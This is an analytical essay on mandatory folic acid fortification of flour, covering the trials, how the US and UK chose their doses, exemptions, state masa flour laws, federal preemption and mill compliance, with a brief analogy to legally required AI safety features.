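# Mandatory food fortification as a precedent for legally required AI safety features

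## What a fortification mandate is and why it bears on AI

Mandatory food fortification legally requires food producers to add a stated nutrient to a food. One of the most closely studied cases is the addition of folic acid to flour. Folic acid is a stable synthetic form of folate, or vitamin B9, that millers can mix into flour. Governments require it mainly to prevent neural tube defects (NTDs), a group of birth defects of the brain and spine. The American rule dates from 1998, and the British one takes effect in December 2026. Lawmakers now face a related choice over artificial intelligence, because they can advise people on how to use AI systems safely or require the companies that make the systems to build the protection in. Fortification is a useful precedent because researchers have had decades to measure its effects.

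### Why advice to take supplements falls short

The neural tube is the part of the embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord. It begins as a flat sheet of cells, which folds over and seals between 21 and 28 days after conception (Ebong, Wilson and colleagues, *Does previous pregnancy experience improve folic acid supplementation uptake?*, 2026). If the tube fails to seal along the spine, the result is spina bifida, which ranges from mild to severely disabling. Failure to seal at the head causes anencephaly, a fatal condition in which much of the brain and skull never forms. Wald, in *Folic acid and neural tube defects* (2022), puts the number of neural tube defects at about 300,000 a year worldwide.

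Cells need folate to make DNA, and the embryo's cells are dividing fast when the neural tube closes. Exactly how folate helps the tube close is still unclear, according to *Biological, dietetic and pharmacological properties of vitamin B9*. The protective effect is not in serious doubt. Estimates of the share of neural tube defects that enough folate would prevent range from about half to Wald's figure of eight in ten.

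Most women learn they are pregnant at around five weeks, according to *National strategies for screening neural tube defects in Saudi Arabia*. Doctors usually count those weeks from the last menstrual period, roughly two weeks before conception, so a woman may find out just as the neural tube is closing. Starting folic acid tablets then probably does little, because folate builds up in the body over weeks and months. British advice, given in the Food Standards Agency's *Folic acid* (2026), is to take 400 micrograms a day, ideally from three months before trying for a baby.

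Taking supplements before conception works only for women who are planning a pregnancy. According to the Saudi review, about 44% of pregnancies worldwide between 2010 and 2014 were unplanned. *Periconceptional Folate Deficiency and Implications in Neural Tube Defects* puts the share at about half and concludes that supplements alone cannot be an effective approach.

Health authorities recognized this early, and in 1992 the US Public Health Service addressed its advice to every woman capable of becoming pregnant (Williams, Mai and colleagues, *Updated Estimates of Neural Tube Defects Prevented by Mandatory Folic Acid Fortification*, 2015). The advice covered unplanned pregnancies, but it asked women to take a tablet every day, possibly for years, to protect a pregnancy that many of them did not expect. The Saudi review cites a 2015 "Safe food" campaign that raised awareness of folic acid from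 27.5% to 60%, while supplement use among women who were not planning a pregnancy rose from 13% to 17%.

Ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Ebong and colleagues reviewed 81 studies covering 826,855 women. Women who had been pregnant before had presumably heard the advice, yet only 31% took folic acid before conception, compared with 38% of women in their first pregnancy. Among women at high medical risk, such as those with epilepsy, the figures were 21% and 39%, though only three studies covered this group. The reviewers rate their main result as low-certainty evidence because the size of the gap varied so much between studies, but it gives no sign that experience solves the problem.

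Most women in England follow the advice to take folic acid, but they start too late for it to prevent a neural tube defect. Schoenaker, Stephenson and colleagues (2026) report in *Falling Use of Preconception Folic Acid Supplements and Neural Tube Defect Prevention* that the share of women taking folic acid before pregnancy fell from 26% in 2020/21 to below 20% in 2024/25, while the share who started once they knew they were pregnant rose from 65% to 69%.

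### Moving the duty to the producer

Under a mandate, the miller adds folic acid to the flour, so the woman does not have to plan, remember or buy anything extra. She gets it from bread even if she has never heard of it, and it is already in her blood on the day she conceives.

Under voluntary fortification, a company may add the nutrient but doesn't have to. British breakfast cereal makers have long added it. The benefit goes only to people who eat those products, and it lasts only as long as the company finds it worthwhile. *Global heterogeneity in folic acid fortification policies* (Quinn, Halsey and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the policies of 193 countries. According to Schoenaker and colleagues' summary of that review, 69 countries had a folic acid mandate, 47 had voluntary fortification and 77 had no policy. Many European countries are in the last two groups. Ireland, where NTDs are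 more common than the European average, opened a consultation on a mandate for non-wholemeal flour in July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Government proposes fortifying flour with folic acid to reduce birth defects* (2026).

The food that carries the added nutrient is called the food vehicle. A good vehicle has to reach nearly everybody. White flour comes close in Britain, where the Food Standards Agency reports that 99% of households buy bread and 76% of people eat white bread. The vehicle also has to pass through factories large enough to add the nutrient and be inspected. *Resilient by Design* (2026), the annual report of the Food Fortification Initiative, a public, private and civic partnership based at Emory University, applies both tests. It treats wheat as a candidate where the supply exceeds 25 grams per person per day and industrial mills process most of it. The initiative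 lists the large number of small rice producers in Peru among the obstacles to monitoring there.

Advice to take supplements is still needed under a mandate. Britain has chosen a low dose of folic acid, 0.25 milligrams per 100 grams of flour, and the Food Standards Agency tells women to keep taking supplements. The UK's chief medical officers acknowledged in 2024 that some women will stop taking them because the flour is now fortified.

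The parallel with AI rests on this transfer of work from many people to a few firms. A small number of companies develop the AI systems that very many people use, and hardly any of those users can inspect a system or change how it behaves. A built-in safety feature is a protection that the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must include before the system reaches users. Some laws now require such features, for instance a referral to a crisis line when someone writes to a companion chatbot about suicide. The user need not have asked for the feature or know that it exists, just as a woman need not know what is in her bread. In both cases, people often discover that they needed the protection only after the harm. The nutrition literature cited above does not draw this comparison, which is an inference from the form of the duty. The comparison also does not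 show that any particular AI feature works, whereas folic acid had been tested in trials before the law required it.

### How many countries have a mandate

In August 2026, 86 countries had laws requiring fortification of at least one industrially milled cereal grain, according to the Food Fortification Initiative's *Global Progress* (2026). Of these, 85 require it for wheat flour, alone or with maize flour or rice, and Papua New Guinea requires it only for rice. When the initiative began in 2002, the total was 38.

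An earlier edition of the same tally, the Food Fortification Initiative's *Global Progress* (2023), listed 94 countries in November 2023. The number has since fallen because the list was corrected, not because countries repealed their mandates. The Initiative explains that it reviewed the mandates with the Global Fortification Data Exchange, a database of national programmes, and removed eight Caribbean countries: Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Dominica, Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis, St Vincent and the Grenadines, and Suriname. Both bodies had counted these countries because of a 1992 fortification standard from CARICOM, the Caribbean Community. A CARICOM standard binds a member state only if that state adopts it. None of the eight had done so, and none had any other law requiring fortification. Consistent with this explanation, the group with a mandate for wheat flour alone shrank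 from 69 to 61 between the two editions, while every other group stayed the same size.

Two specialist bodies had therefore credited eight countries with a law that did not exist. The initiative still gives the 2002 figure as 38, though that figure may contain some of the same error, since the Caribbean standard was already ten years old by then. Even after a correction of that size, the number would still have grown since 2002.

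The Food Fortification Initiative's count of 86 includes any country whose law requires at least iron or folic acid, so the number that require folic acid is lower. *A global update on the status of prevention* (Wagh, Kancherla and colleagues, 2024) found 69 countries with grain mandates that include folic acid, using data for 2022. The initiative's *BDRP Annual Conference* (2026), a summary of research presented that June, gives 69 again for 2024 and does not mention the Caribbean correction. The Philippines, for example, is on the list of 86 for both wheat flour and rice, but the initiative is still working with the government there to get folic acid into the wheat flour standard. Nutrition Connect, an online platform on nutrition, used a wider definition and in October 2024 counted over 143 countries that mandate fortification of at least one staple food of any kind.

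All of these are counts of laws. By weight, the Food Fortification Initiative estimates that only 23.3% of the world's industrially milled wheat flour, maize flour and rice was fortified in 2025, slightly less than the 23.7% of the year before. Some of the unfortified grain is in countries without a mandate, such as China, and some comes from mills that don't comply with the law. The initiative attributes some of the latest dip to new data showing lower compliance than it had assumed. The estimate is rough because it depends on a yearly survey of national partners, few of whom reply, and the initiative warns that the results may not match actual practice.

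### From the law to the births

A fortification mandate depends on several steps to produce healthy births, and it can fail at any one of them while the others look sound. The first step comes before the law, when trials test folic acid in women who take it as a tablet. The decisive trial was in 1991. Regulators then have to convert the daily dose into a concentration in flour, although they control only how much the miller adds, not how much bread people eat. The United States chose 140 micrograms per 100 grams of grain product, and Britain chose 250 micrograms per 100 grams of flour.

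Rohner, Wirth and colleagues (2023) divide the reach of fortified food in countries with mandates into stages: the share of households that eat the food at all, the share that eat it in an industrially processed form, and the share that eat it with the nutrient added. Effective coverage, a stricter measure, is the share of the intended population that eats adequately fortified food, and it can be low even in a country with a good law.

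Inspection is supposed to close that gap, but it requires laboratories as well as inspectors. Peru's proposed guidelines for rice first required government laboratories to test for ten nutrients. The laboratories lacked the capacity, and the Food Fortification Initiative recommended testing for three or four. Even a competent check at the mill can miss problems that arise later. In February 2026 India suspended the distribution of fortified rice through its welfare schemes. A government-commissioned study by IIT Kharagpur, an engineering institute, had found that the rice often sat in central warehouses for two to three years, and that its iron, folic acid and vitamin B12 degraded over that time. Rice that met the standard when it left the mill could have lost much of its added nutrient content before anyone ate it.

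Blood tests can show whether the added vitamin has reached people, which inspection misses. Folate in red blood cells reflects intake over about four months, so it can provide this evidence well before there are enough births to count. Birth-defect registries record the outcome itself, usually as prevalence at birth (the number of cases per 10,000 births), and some also count cases that doctors find before birth. Much of this evidence comes from studies that compare a population before and after a mandate, without a group that did not receive the fortified food. Such a study cannot by itself rule out the effect of some other change in the same years. A rise in blood folate at the right time makes the flour a much more credible explanation, and the absence of a rise would count against it. Many programmes may never measure the health impact, a step that the Food Fortification Initiative's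 four-phase plan for countries puts at the very end, to be done "when applicable".

The last step is to look for harm among far more people than the mandate aims to protect. Unlike a supplement, which a woman decides to take, fortified flour also reaches men, children and the elderly. None of them chose the dose, and most have nothing to gain from the prevention of NTDs.

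## From clinical trials to a legal dose

The women in the clinical trials of folic acid took it as pills, at higher doses than a few slices of bread could supply. Regulators had to extrapolate from pills to bread, and from a few thousand women planning a pregnancy to the whole population. The dose they chose was a compromise between those two groups.

### What the trials tested

Researchers had suspected since 1964 that folic acid was involved in neural tube defects. In 1980 a team led by Smithells reported giving a mixture of eight vitamins, including 0.36 milligrams of folic acid, to women who had already had an affected pregnancy. Their risk of another was about one-seventh that of women who did not take the mixture. However, the comparison group consisted of women who had declined to take part or were already pregnant. Women who volunteer to take vitamins may also eat better, so the vitamins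 might explain only part of the difference.

The Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of research in Britain, paid for a trial that could separate the two explanations. *Prevention of neural tube defects* (Wald and Sneddon, 1991) reports that doctors at 33 centres in seven countries recruited 1,817 women who had had an affected pregnancy and were planning another. Each woman was randomly assigned capsules containing folic acid, seven other vitamins, both or neither, and took one a day until the twelfth week of pregnancy. Neither she nor her doctor knew which she had. The dose of folic acid was 4 milligrams, ten times what health authorities now advise for most women. The researchers chose it because a negative result at a lower dose would have left open whether a higher one worked.

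By April 1991 the researchers knew the outcomes of 1,195 pregnancies. There were 6 neural tube defects among the 593 women who took folic acid and 21 among the 602 who did not, a reduction of 72%. The other vitamins had no clear effect. The committee monitoring the data then recommended stopping the trial. Stopping early on a good result tends to exaggerate it, but a correction lowered the estimate only to 67%. The small number of cases is a larger source of uncertainty, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 88%.

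The women in the MRC trial had about ten times the usual risk, whereas more than 95% of affected pregnancies occur in women who have never had one before. Wald and Sneddon argued that the result should also apply to these women, since a woman's first and second affected pregnancies are unlikely to have separate causes. If genes and diet multiply each other's effect on risk, folic acid should prevent the same proportion of first cases as of later ones. They were more cautious about the dose. A smaller amount would probably work, "though possibly less so", and measuring the difference would take a very large trial. They also acknowledged that a trial big enough to prove a benefit is usually too small to settle whether a measure is safe for a whole population. They still urged governments to consider fortifying staple foods, because it would be hard to get supplements to everyone.

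A Hungarian trial provided direct evidence on first cases. *Prevention of the first occurrence of neural-tube defects by periconceptional vitamin supplementation* (1992) reports that women planning a pregnancy took either a tablet with 0.8 milligrams of folic acid, 11 other vitamins and various minerals, or a tablet of trace elements with a very low dose of vitamin C. There were no neural tube defects among 2,104 women in the vitamin group and six among 2,052 in the other. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. The result is fragile, because one case in the vitamin group would have raised that probability above the usual 5% threshold. The trial also could not separate the effect of folic acid from that of the tablet's other ingredients, although the MRC result makes folic acid the obvious candidate.

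Westmark (2026), in *Reassessing Mandatory Folic Acid Fortification for Neural Tube Defect Prevention*, objects that neither trial is a sound basis for fortifying American food. Recurrent cases may owe more to genes or metabolism than to a shortage of folate, and Hungary had a very different economy. These are fair reasons to doubt that the effect would be the same size in the general American population. Westmark also discusses a study by Werler and colleagues in Boston, Philadelphia and Toronto, which looked at a dose closer to an ordinary one. It compared mothers of babies with neural tube defects with mothers of babies with other malformations, and found about 60% lower risk with 0.4 milligrams of folic acid a day. The mothers had to remember what they had taken, and those who knew the hypothesis may have remembered differently. Westmark is mistaken, however, in objecting that the study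 had an abnormally high baseline of 1,500 defects per 10,000. In a study of this design, the researchers decide how many affected and unaffected families to recruit, so the ratio between them is not a rate in any population.

The largest study of 0.4 milligrams of folic acid taken alone was in China, where health workers asked women to take a daily pill from their premarital examination until the end of the third month of pregnancy. *Prevention of neural-tube defects with folic acid in China* (1999) covers almost 250,000 women from the 1993 to 1995 campaign. In the north, where neural-tube defects were common, the rate was 4.8 per 1,000 pregnancies among women who took no folic acid and 1.0 among those who took it around conception. In the south, the rates were 1.0 and 0.6. The reduction reached 85% among northern women who took their pills more than 80% of the time, but was 41% in the south,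 with a confidence interval from 3% to 64%.

The southern figure is the better guide for the United States, because the American public health agency, CDC (2005), describes the south's baseline rate of defects as similar to the American one. Extra folate can prevent a smaller share of defects where fewer of them are due to a lack of folate. Like the 1980 study, the Chinese study compared women who took the pills with women who did not, without random assignment. Its results appeared in November 1999, nearly two years after the American mandate began, so they could support the policy only in retrospect.

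None of these studies tested flour at the concentration that any law later required. Trials had established that the active ingredient works, but the effect of the mandated flour was still a prediction, which qualifies the earlier contrast with AI safety features.

### Why the United States chose 140 micrograms

After the MRC result, American officials first concentrated on women at high risk. The CDC warned doctors in August 1991 that 4 milligrams of folic acid a day could hide the anaemia that reveals a vitamin B12 deficiency while nerve damage continued. The 1992 advice for all women who could become pregnant was therefore to take much less, 400 micrograms (0.4 milligrams) a day. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates most American food, then had to decide how much of that amount flour should supply. In *Food Labeling* (January 1993), the FDA endorsed the advice but refused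 to let food companies advertise the link between folic acid and neural tube defects. It proposed fortification in October 1993 and settled the rules in March 1996.

The FDA's *Food Additives Permitted for Direct Addition to Food for Human Consumption* (1996) explains the agency's reasoning. The law required a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for everyone who would eat an additive. The FDA set the safe upper limit at 1 milligram of folate a day, mainly because of the risk to people with undiagnosed B12 deficiency. It had too little evidence to call higher intakes safe, but it did not claim that harm begins at 1 milligram.

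Some critics wanted the limit set below 500 micrograms, citing reports of masked anaemia at low doses. Others called 1 milligram "arbitrary" and "paranoid" and proposed 1.5 to 2 milligrams, or pointed out that British doctors were prescribing up to 5 milligrams. The FDA replied that the British dose was for women under medical supervision who had already had an affected pregnancy, and that the published reports on intakes between 1 and 5 milligrams covered only 31 people. It had asked for data on long-term use above 1 milligram and received none. The FDA's choice was defensible for an ingredient that people would eat for life without being asked, but it treated missing evidence as a reason against a higher dose, even though a lower dose would leave some defects unprevented.

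Once the limit was set, the FDA modelled how much folate people of different ages and sexes would consume if manufacturers added 70, 140 or 350 micrograms to every 100 grams of grain product. It included the breakfast cereals and supplements that people already consumed, and paid particular attention to "high consumers". At 70 micrograms, adults stayed below the limit. At 140, people over 50 who ate a lot of grain products and took supplements came close to the limit but didn't exceed it. At 350, high consumers in several groups could exceed it. If juice and dairy products were fortified too, intake would exceed the limit in most age groups even at 70 micrograms. The agency therefore confined the mandate to grain, which 90% of women of childbearing age ate every day.

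Of the levels tested, 140 micrograms was the highest that kept the heaviest consumers within the limit. The need to protect older people who took supplements had in effect determined the dose for young women. The FDA acknowledged that the limit restricted how far fortification alone could raise every woman's intake toward 400 micrograms. It tried to make up some of the difference by allowing breakfast cereals with up to 400 micrograms a serving, which women could choose to eat. Only 3% to 6% of cereals contained that much, and the agency said it might reconsider if the share grew substantially.

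The FDA also kept the dose down by counting all folate towards the 1 milligram limit, including the natural folate in food. Several commenters wanted it to count only added folic acid, since that was what people in the reports of masked anaemia had taken. The agency answered that those patients had also eaten an unknown amount of natural folate, and that both forms seemed able to mask the anaemia.

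The CDC, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the March of Dimes (a charity concerned with birth defects) and other groups had argued for 350 micrograms. They relied on models predicting that 140 micrograms would reduce neural tube defects by only about 20%. When the dispute threatened to hold up fortification, several of them asked the FDA to adopt 140, hoping it would consider a higher level later.

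The main rule, the FDA's *Food Standards* (1996), took effect on 1 January 1998. It turned the basic level into requirements of 95 to 309 micrograms of folic acid per 100 grams, depending on the product. The current regulation for enriched flour, eCFR's *Enriched flour*, requires 0.7 milligrams per pound. Crider, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Folic Acid and the Prevention of Birth Defects*, convert this to 154 micrograms per 100 grams, about 10% more than the figure usually quoted.

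### Did policymakers expect a 70% fall?

Westmark states that American policymakers predicted a 70% decrease in neural tube defects, but gives no source for the figure. Evidence from the period suggests that they expected a much smaller decrease. When the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services announced the rule in February 1996, it quoted the CDC's director, David Satcher, who put the number of affected pregnancies at about 4,000 a year and expected fortification to "help prevent many cases". A 70% decrease would have meant 2,800 fewer affected pregnancies a year. The CDC and its allies cited models with a 20% decrease, which would have meant 800 fewer.

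The 70% figure probably comes from the MRC trial, which used a daily dose of 4 milligrams, about forty times the roughly 100 micrograms that American planners expected flour to add to the average diet. A fall of a quarter under the mandate would be a serious disappointment against a forecast of 70%, but a modest success against one of 20%.

### Why Britain chose 250 micrograms

British regulators could draw on two more decades of data. The Committee on Toxicity (2023), which advises the British government on chemicals in food, traces the choice of 250 micrograms per 100 grams of flour to a model commissioned by Food Standards Scotland. Mayer, Craig and Horgan (2017) describe the model in *Stochastic modelling to estimate the potential impact of fortification of flour*. They tested six doses from 100 to 450 micrograms. They used a national diet survey to recalculate each participant's intake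 as if the flour in their food had been fortified, and the survey's blood samples to predict how much each person's folate would rise. Finally, for women of childbearing age, they used a relationship published in 1995 to estimate the risk of a neural tube defect from red-cell folate.

The predictions for individuals are very uncertain, partly because the blood samples and food diaries were on average eight weeks apart. Mayer and colleagues expected these errors to average out, which is reasonable if they are random. But averaging would not correct a mistake in the 1995 relationship, on which every estimate of prevented cases depends.

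For adults the British model used an upper limit of 1 milligram a day, the same as in America, but it counted only folic acid, not natural folate, which left more room for fortification. The limits for children were lower, starting at 200 micrograms a day for those aged one to three. Mayer and colleagues found that very few people over 65 who appeared deficient in vitamin B12 would exceed the adult limit. They also found that limiting the dose in supplements would remove much of the excess among other people, which suggests that supplements contributed heavily to it.

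They estimated that the highest doses would reduce the risk of neural tube defects by 20% to 25%. The official forecast for 250 micrograms is close to the bottom of that range. The UK government's *Birth defects prevented by fortifying flour with folic acid* (2024) predicted about 200 fewer cases a year, or 20%. Mayer and colleagues put the annual total at 1,043, or 1,110 including genetic cases, so 200 would be 19% or 18%.

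A reduction of a fifth is much smaller than the MRC's 72%, but no dose could be expected to achieve 72% in Britain today, because the rate is already down to 1.2 or 1.3 per 1,000 births and some women take supplements. Mayer and colleagues cite two estimates of the lowest rate achievable with folate, 0.6 and 0.83 per 1,000. On those figures, even ideal folate levels in every woman would prevent only about a third to a half of the remaining cases.

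### From flour to a daily dose

The folic acid a person gets from flour equals the grams of flour eaten multiplied by the legal concentration and divided by 100. The table shows the result for three daily amounts of flour, assuming that all of it is fortified at exactly the required level and that baking destroys none of the vitamin.

| Flour eaten per day | US, original basis (140 µg per 100 g) | US, current text (154 µg per 100 g) | UK (250 µg per 100 g) |
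|---|---|---|---|
| 50 g | 70 µg | 77 µg | 125 µg |
| 100 g | 140 µg | 154 µg | 250 µg |
| 200 g | 280 µg | 308 µg | 500 µg |

To get the recommended 400 micrograms of folic acid a day from flour alone, a woman would have to eat 286 grams of flour fortified at the original American level, or 160 grams at the British level. To match the 4 milligrams used in the MRC trial, she would have to eat 1.6 kilograms of British flour a day.

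Even these figures slightly overstate how much folic acid a woman gets from flour compared with a tablet. According to Mayer and colleagues, the body absorbs nearly all the folic acid in a tablet taken without food, but about 85% of the folic acid in a meal. A woman who eats 100 grams of British flour would therefore absorb about 210 micrograms, roughly half of what she would get from the recommended tablet.

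The same calculation shows why regulators hesitated to set a higher dose. An adult would need to eat 400 grams of British flour a day to get 1 milligram from flour alone, but a two-year-old would reach the 200-microgram limit with 80 grams. The table understates American intakes because the US mandate also covers enriched rice and maize meal, while Britain fortifies only wheat flour and exempts wholemeal.

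### Britain's 35-year wait

Britain had strong reasons to require fortification first. The MRC had paid for the decisive trial, 17 of the 33 centres were in the United Kingdom, and the country had had one of the world's highest rates of neural tube defects. But in December 1992, the government advised women to take supplements instead. The United States issued a final rule on fortification less than five years after the trial was published. In Britain, discussion of fortification began in the 1990s and the government's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition recommended it in 2006, according to the Food Standards Agency and UK Flour Millers, the industry's trade body.

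Ministers took fifteen more years to agree. Officials updated the intake model in 2007 and 2008, and Food Standards Scotland commissioned the new one in 2016. The advisers also reported on whether folic acid might raise the risk of bowel cancer, and Mayer and colleagues mention continuing concern about older people with B12 deficiency. The committee's chair, Ian Young, said in 2024 that it had consistently recommended fortification since 2006, so a change in scientific advice did not cause the delay.

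The government decided to proceed in 2021, and the regulations for England followed on 14 November 2024. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland made their own. Millers got 24 months to adapt, until 13 December 2026, which is more than 35 years after the trial was published. Besides preventing the 200 cases a year, the UK government expects the measure to save the health service £20 million over ten years.

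At the forecast rate of 200 cases a year, fortified flour would have prevented roughly 3,000 cases by now if the government had accepted the advisers' recommendation in 2006 and taken the same five years between decision and deadline that Britain eventually took. Starting in 2006 itself would have prevented about 4,000, but a government needs time to consult and legislate. Starting alongside the United States in 1998 would have prevented about 5,800, though Britain would probably have chosen a lower dose then and prevented fewer cases each year.

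These totals assume that the number of births, the underlying rate of defects and the use of supplements stayed the same, and that the model's 20% figure is correct. They count all affected pregnancies, including those that end in termination or stillbirth, so the number of children born with a disability because of the delay would be much smaller. In the MRC trial, 23 of the 27 women whose pregnancies were affected had a termination.

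## Which foods are covered and whether mills comply

Mandatory fortification protects only people who eat the foods it covers. A British woman who eats only wholemeal bread, and no other flour products, will get no folic acid from the new mandate. In most American states, a woman who eats corn tortillas instead of wheat bread will get folic acid from them only if the manufacturer has chosen to add it. People who do eat the covered foods still depend on mills to add the required amount, and many mills add too little or none.

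### How governments choose a food vehicle

More countries require added nutrients in salt than in any other food. The OECD's literature review *Regulatory governance of large-scale food fortification* (2024) uses data from the Global Fortification Data Exchange to count 123 countries with a mandate for salt, 85 for wheat flour, 32 for oil, 18 for maize flour and 8 for rice.

The choice of which food to fortify depends partly on how well the nutrient mixes with it. Vitamins A and D dissolve in fat, so producers can blend them into cooking oil with only moderate heating. Folic acid is a powder and mixes easily with flour. Rice is harder to fortify because people eat the grains whole. ATNi's *VitaMin 2026* (2026), a study of India and Kenya by a Dutch foundation that monitors the food industry, describes the method India recommends, in which manufacturers make a dough of rice flour, vitamins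 and minerals, press it into pieces shaped like rice grains, and blend these with ordinary rice.

According to the OECD, mandates suit countries where the health problem is urgent, consumers are not asking for the product and fairly few companies process the food. Voluntary fortification can work better where consumers already want it, and some governments use it to prepare for a mandate. Vietnam introduced voluntary fortification of fish sauce with iron in 2003 and passed a decree making food fortification mandatory in 2016.

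In Kenya, maize reaches the most people and is the hardest food to regulate. Kenyans eat an average of 62 kilograms of it a year. ATNi reports about 150 registered large maize millers and an estimated 10,000 small and medium-sized ones. Only about 24 large and medium-sized millers produce wheat flour, but mainly people in cities eat it. Kenya requires both flours to be fortified only when they are packaged. That leaves out the small hammer mills, many of which grind customers' own grain for a fee and have no equipment for adding vitamins.

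In April 2026 Ethiopia became the first country to adopt a mandatory standard for salt containing both iodine and folic acid, according to *Nourishing Progress* (2026), a report by the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition (GAIN), which promotes fortification. Fortifying salt lets the country deliver folic acid without relying on flour mills alone, and GAIN puts the extra cost at one US cent per person per year. The distribution system for salt already exists, since iodized salt reaches 89% of households worldwide.

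### What exemptions leave out

Britain's folic acid rule exempts wholemeal flour, as its older fortification rules did. Millers there began adding calcium to non-wholemeal flour in 1941, and governments later required iron, niacin and thiamine in the same flour. A woman who chooses wholemeal bread may still get some folic acid from cakes, biscuits and other foods made with white flour.

The British rules also exempt mills that produce less than 500 tonnes of flour a year, as Morey (2025) explains in *Bread and flour regulations amended to help protect health of babies*. The aim is to spare small businesses a disproportionate burden. If each customer eats 100 grams of flour a day, 500 tonnes is enough for about 14,000 people, so a handful of such mills would make little difference to a national programme. The same kind of exemption leaves far more food unfortified in a country like Kenya,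 where small mills grind much of the staple food.

Australia exempts organic flour from its folic acid mandate. The exemption lets people avoid the added vitamin, but it also removes the protection from women who buy organic bread for other reasons and don't know it is exempt.

### The gap for corn masa flour

The 1998 US mandate left out corn masa, a dough made from maize cooked with lime, and the flour made by drying it. Both are used to make tortillas, tamales and pupusas, everyday foods in many Latino households. Hispanic women are twice as likely as other women to have a child with an NTD, according to *New ingredient mandated for Latin American kitchen, restaurant plates in NJ* (Sundaram, 2026). Diet may not explain the whole difference, but people who eat masa instead of enriched wheat flour get less folic acid from the mandate.

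In 2016 the FDA allowed companies to add folic acid to masa flour without requiring it, and few seem to have done so. As late as September 2026, M. Teresa Ruiz, the majority leader of the New Jersey Senate, described masa products as "not currently fortified with folic acid". She was promoting a bill at the time, so her statement is not a precise measure of uptake. A 2023 study that Sundaram cites found that the permission had not significantly changed NTD rates in Hispanic neighbourhoods. This result reflects the effect of the permission more than that of the vitamin, because rates could not have fallen much if companies were not adding it.

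Voluntary fortification sometimes works. Indian companies voluntarily fortify 70% of the packaged cooking oil sold commercially, according to ATNi. The process is simple, and about 300 large and medium-sized companies produce most of the fortified oil. Sellers of masa flour apparently had less reason to fortify their product, and women who would benefit from folic acid may not look for it on labels.

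California became the first state to require folic acid in masa flour, starting in January 2026. New Jersey followed on 28 September, when Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a law that took effect immediately. The law requires 0.7 milligrams of folic acid per pound of masa flour, the same concentration as the federal rule for enriched wheat flour, and 0.4 milligrams per pound of dough. Dough contains water, so the lower figure is roughly what fortified flour would supply after mixing. Covering dough also applies the law to businesses that make masa directly from maize instead of from flour. Snack foods such as tortilla chips are exempt.

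New York legislators have introduced a similar bill, and one in Florida failed in committee. *Adding folic acid to food can save newborn babies* (2026), an article by the campaign organization Environmental Working Group, lists Alabama as another state with a masa mandate. It is too early to know whether any of these laws has reduced birth defects, because the first babies conceived after California's law took effect were not due until the autumn of 2026.

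### Would the FRESH Act override the state laws?

A federal bill could end this state-by-state approach. In April 2026 Representative Kat Cammack, a Florida Republican, published a discussion draft of the FRESH Act, which would make federal rules on food ingredients override state ones. EWG argues that the bill would void the masa mandates in California and Alabama and prevent other states from passing their own. New Jersey's later law would be affected in the same way.

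The bill's text largely supports this reading. Section 1301 of the House of Representatives' *FDA Review and Evaluation for Safe, Healthy and Affordable Foods Act* (2026) would override "any and all State requirements or prohibitions" on the use, labelling, sale or marketing of food in interstate commerce, unless they are identical to the requirements in five listed sections of federal law. Those sections cover matters such as additives, colourings and infant formula, and none requires folic acid in masa. A state could not protect its masa law by copying the federal folic acid rule for wheat flour, because that rule is a food standard and comes under a section that is not on the list.

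Section 1301 contains no exception for fortification. It exempts requirements that voters adopted by initiative or referendum before September 1997, which would protect California's law on cancer warnings but not the recent masa laws. The main uncertainty is the phrase "in interstate commerce". A court might decide that it does not cover a tortilla maker whose dough never leaves the state, but it would still cover packaged flour from a national brand.

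Lynn and Broad Leib (2026), of Harvard Law School's food policy clinic, also conclude in *The Proposed Federal "FRESH" Act and the Impact of Its Preemption Provision* that the draft could displace state folic acid requirements. EWG cites their analysis as a warning about the laws in California and Alabama, but their example is the failed Florida bill. They also thank an EWG employee for comments on the report, so it is not fully independent support for EWG's position. The wording of the bill is better evidence than either document.

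Food companies want one national standard. The frozen-food trade association AFFI argues in *Support the FRESH and Affordable Foods Act of 2026* that differing state bans and disclosure rules make food production harder, and that uniform rules would prevent unnecessary price increases. Chu (2026) reports in *Food industry lines up behind House bill to deflect RFK Jr* that makers of ultraprocessed food were lobbying for the draft House bill in June.

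The case for uniformity is weaker for masa than for ingredient bans because, according to Sundaram, the New Jersey and California rules are similar. The FDA could also make the rules uniform by requiring folic acid in masa nationwide, which section 1301 would not prevent. But states can act while the federal government waits. Lynn and Broad Leib point out that New York City and California restricted artificial trans fats years before the FDA did, and the masa laws follow that pattern. Congress faces a similar choice over state AI laws. In early November the bill to block state food chemical laws was still a draft, according to Save US Farms' *States Restrict Food Chemicals. A Draft Bill Would Block Them* (2026).

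### How mills add the vitamin and inspectors check it

The amounts involved are tiny. Britain requires 2.5 grams of folic acid per tonne of flour (250 micrograms per 100 grams). Mills therefore buy a premix, a powder in which a supplier has already blended the vitamins and minerals in the right proportions. Premix accounts for 70% to 90% of the total cost of a fortification programme, according to GAIN, so using less of it is an obvious way for a mill to save money.

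A mill can also buy bad premix without realizing it. Companies often rely on a certificate of analysis, in which the supplier reports its own test results. People in the Indian oil industry told ATNi that traders divide bulk premix into smaller batches, often for smaller companies, and that poor storage and handling can damage it. One supplier said that some blends sell for less than the cheapest raw materials needed to make them. If so, those blends probably contain too little of the vitamins.

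At the mill, a feeder (also called a doser) releases premix into the moving flour at a set rate. Workers have to match that rate to the flow of flour and keep the feeder full. A mill that has a feeder may still produce unfortified flour if the premix runs out or someone turns the feeder off.

If a mill knows how much premix each tonne of flour needs, an inspector can use its records to check whether it added enough, by comparing the premix it used with the flour it produced. In ForTrace, India's online system for fortified rice, makers of premix and fortified kernels record their production, sales and use of raw materials every day, and upload laboratory results for each batch. Companies supply all the numbers in these records, so inspectors also need to check stocks and purchases.

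India requires laboratory tests of the premix, the fortified kernels and the finished rice. Once licensed, a kernel manufacturer must submit a new test report every six months, but further inspections are not mandatory. In the Indian oil industry, even accredited laboratories produce inconsistent results because they lack standard methods. A Kenyan food producer told ATNi that the authorities can test for only some nutrients, and that the others are often below the required levels.

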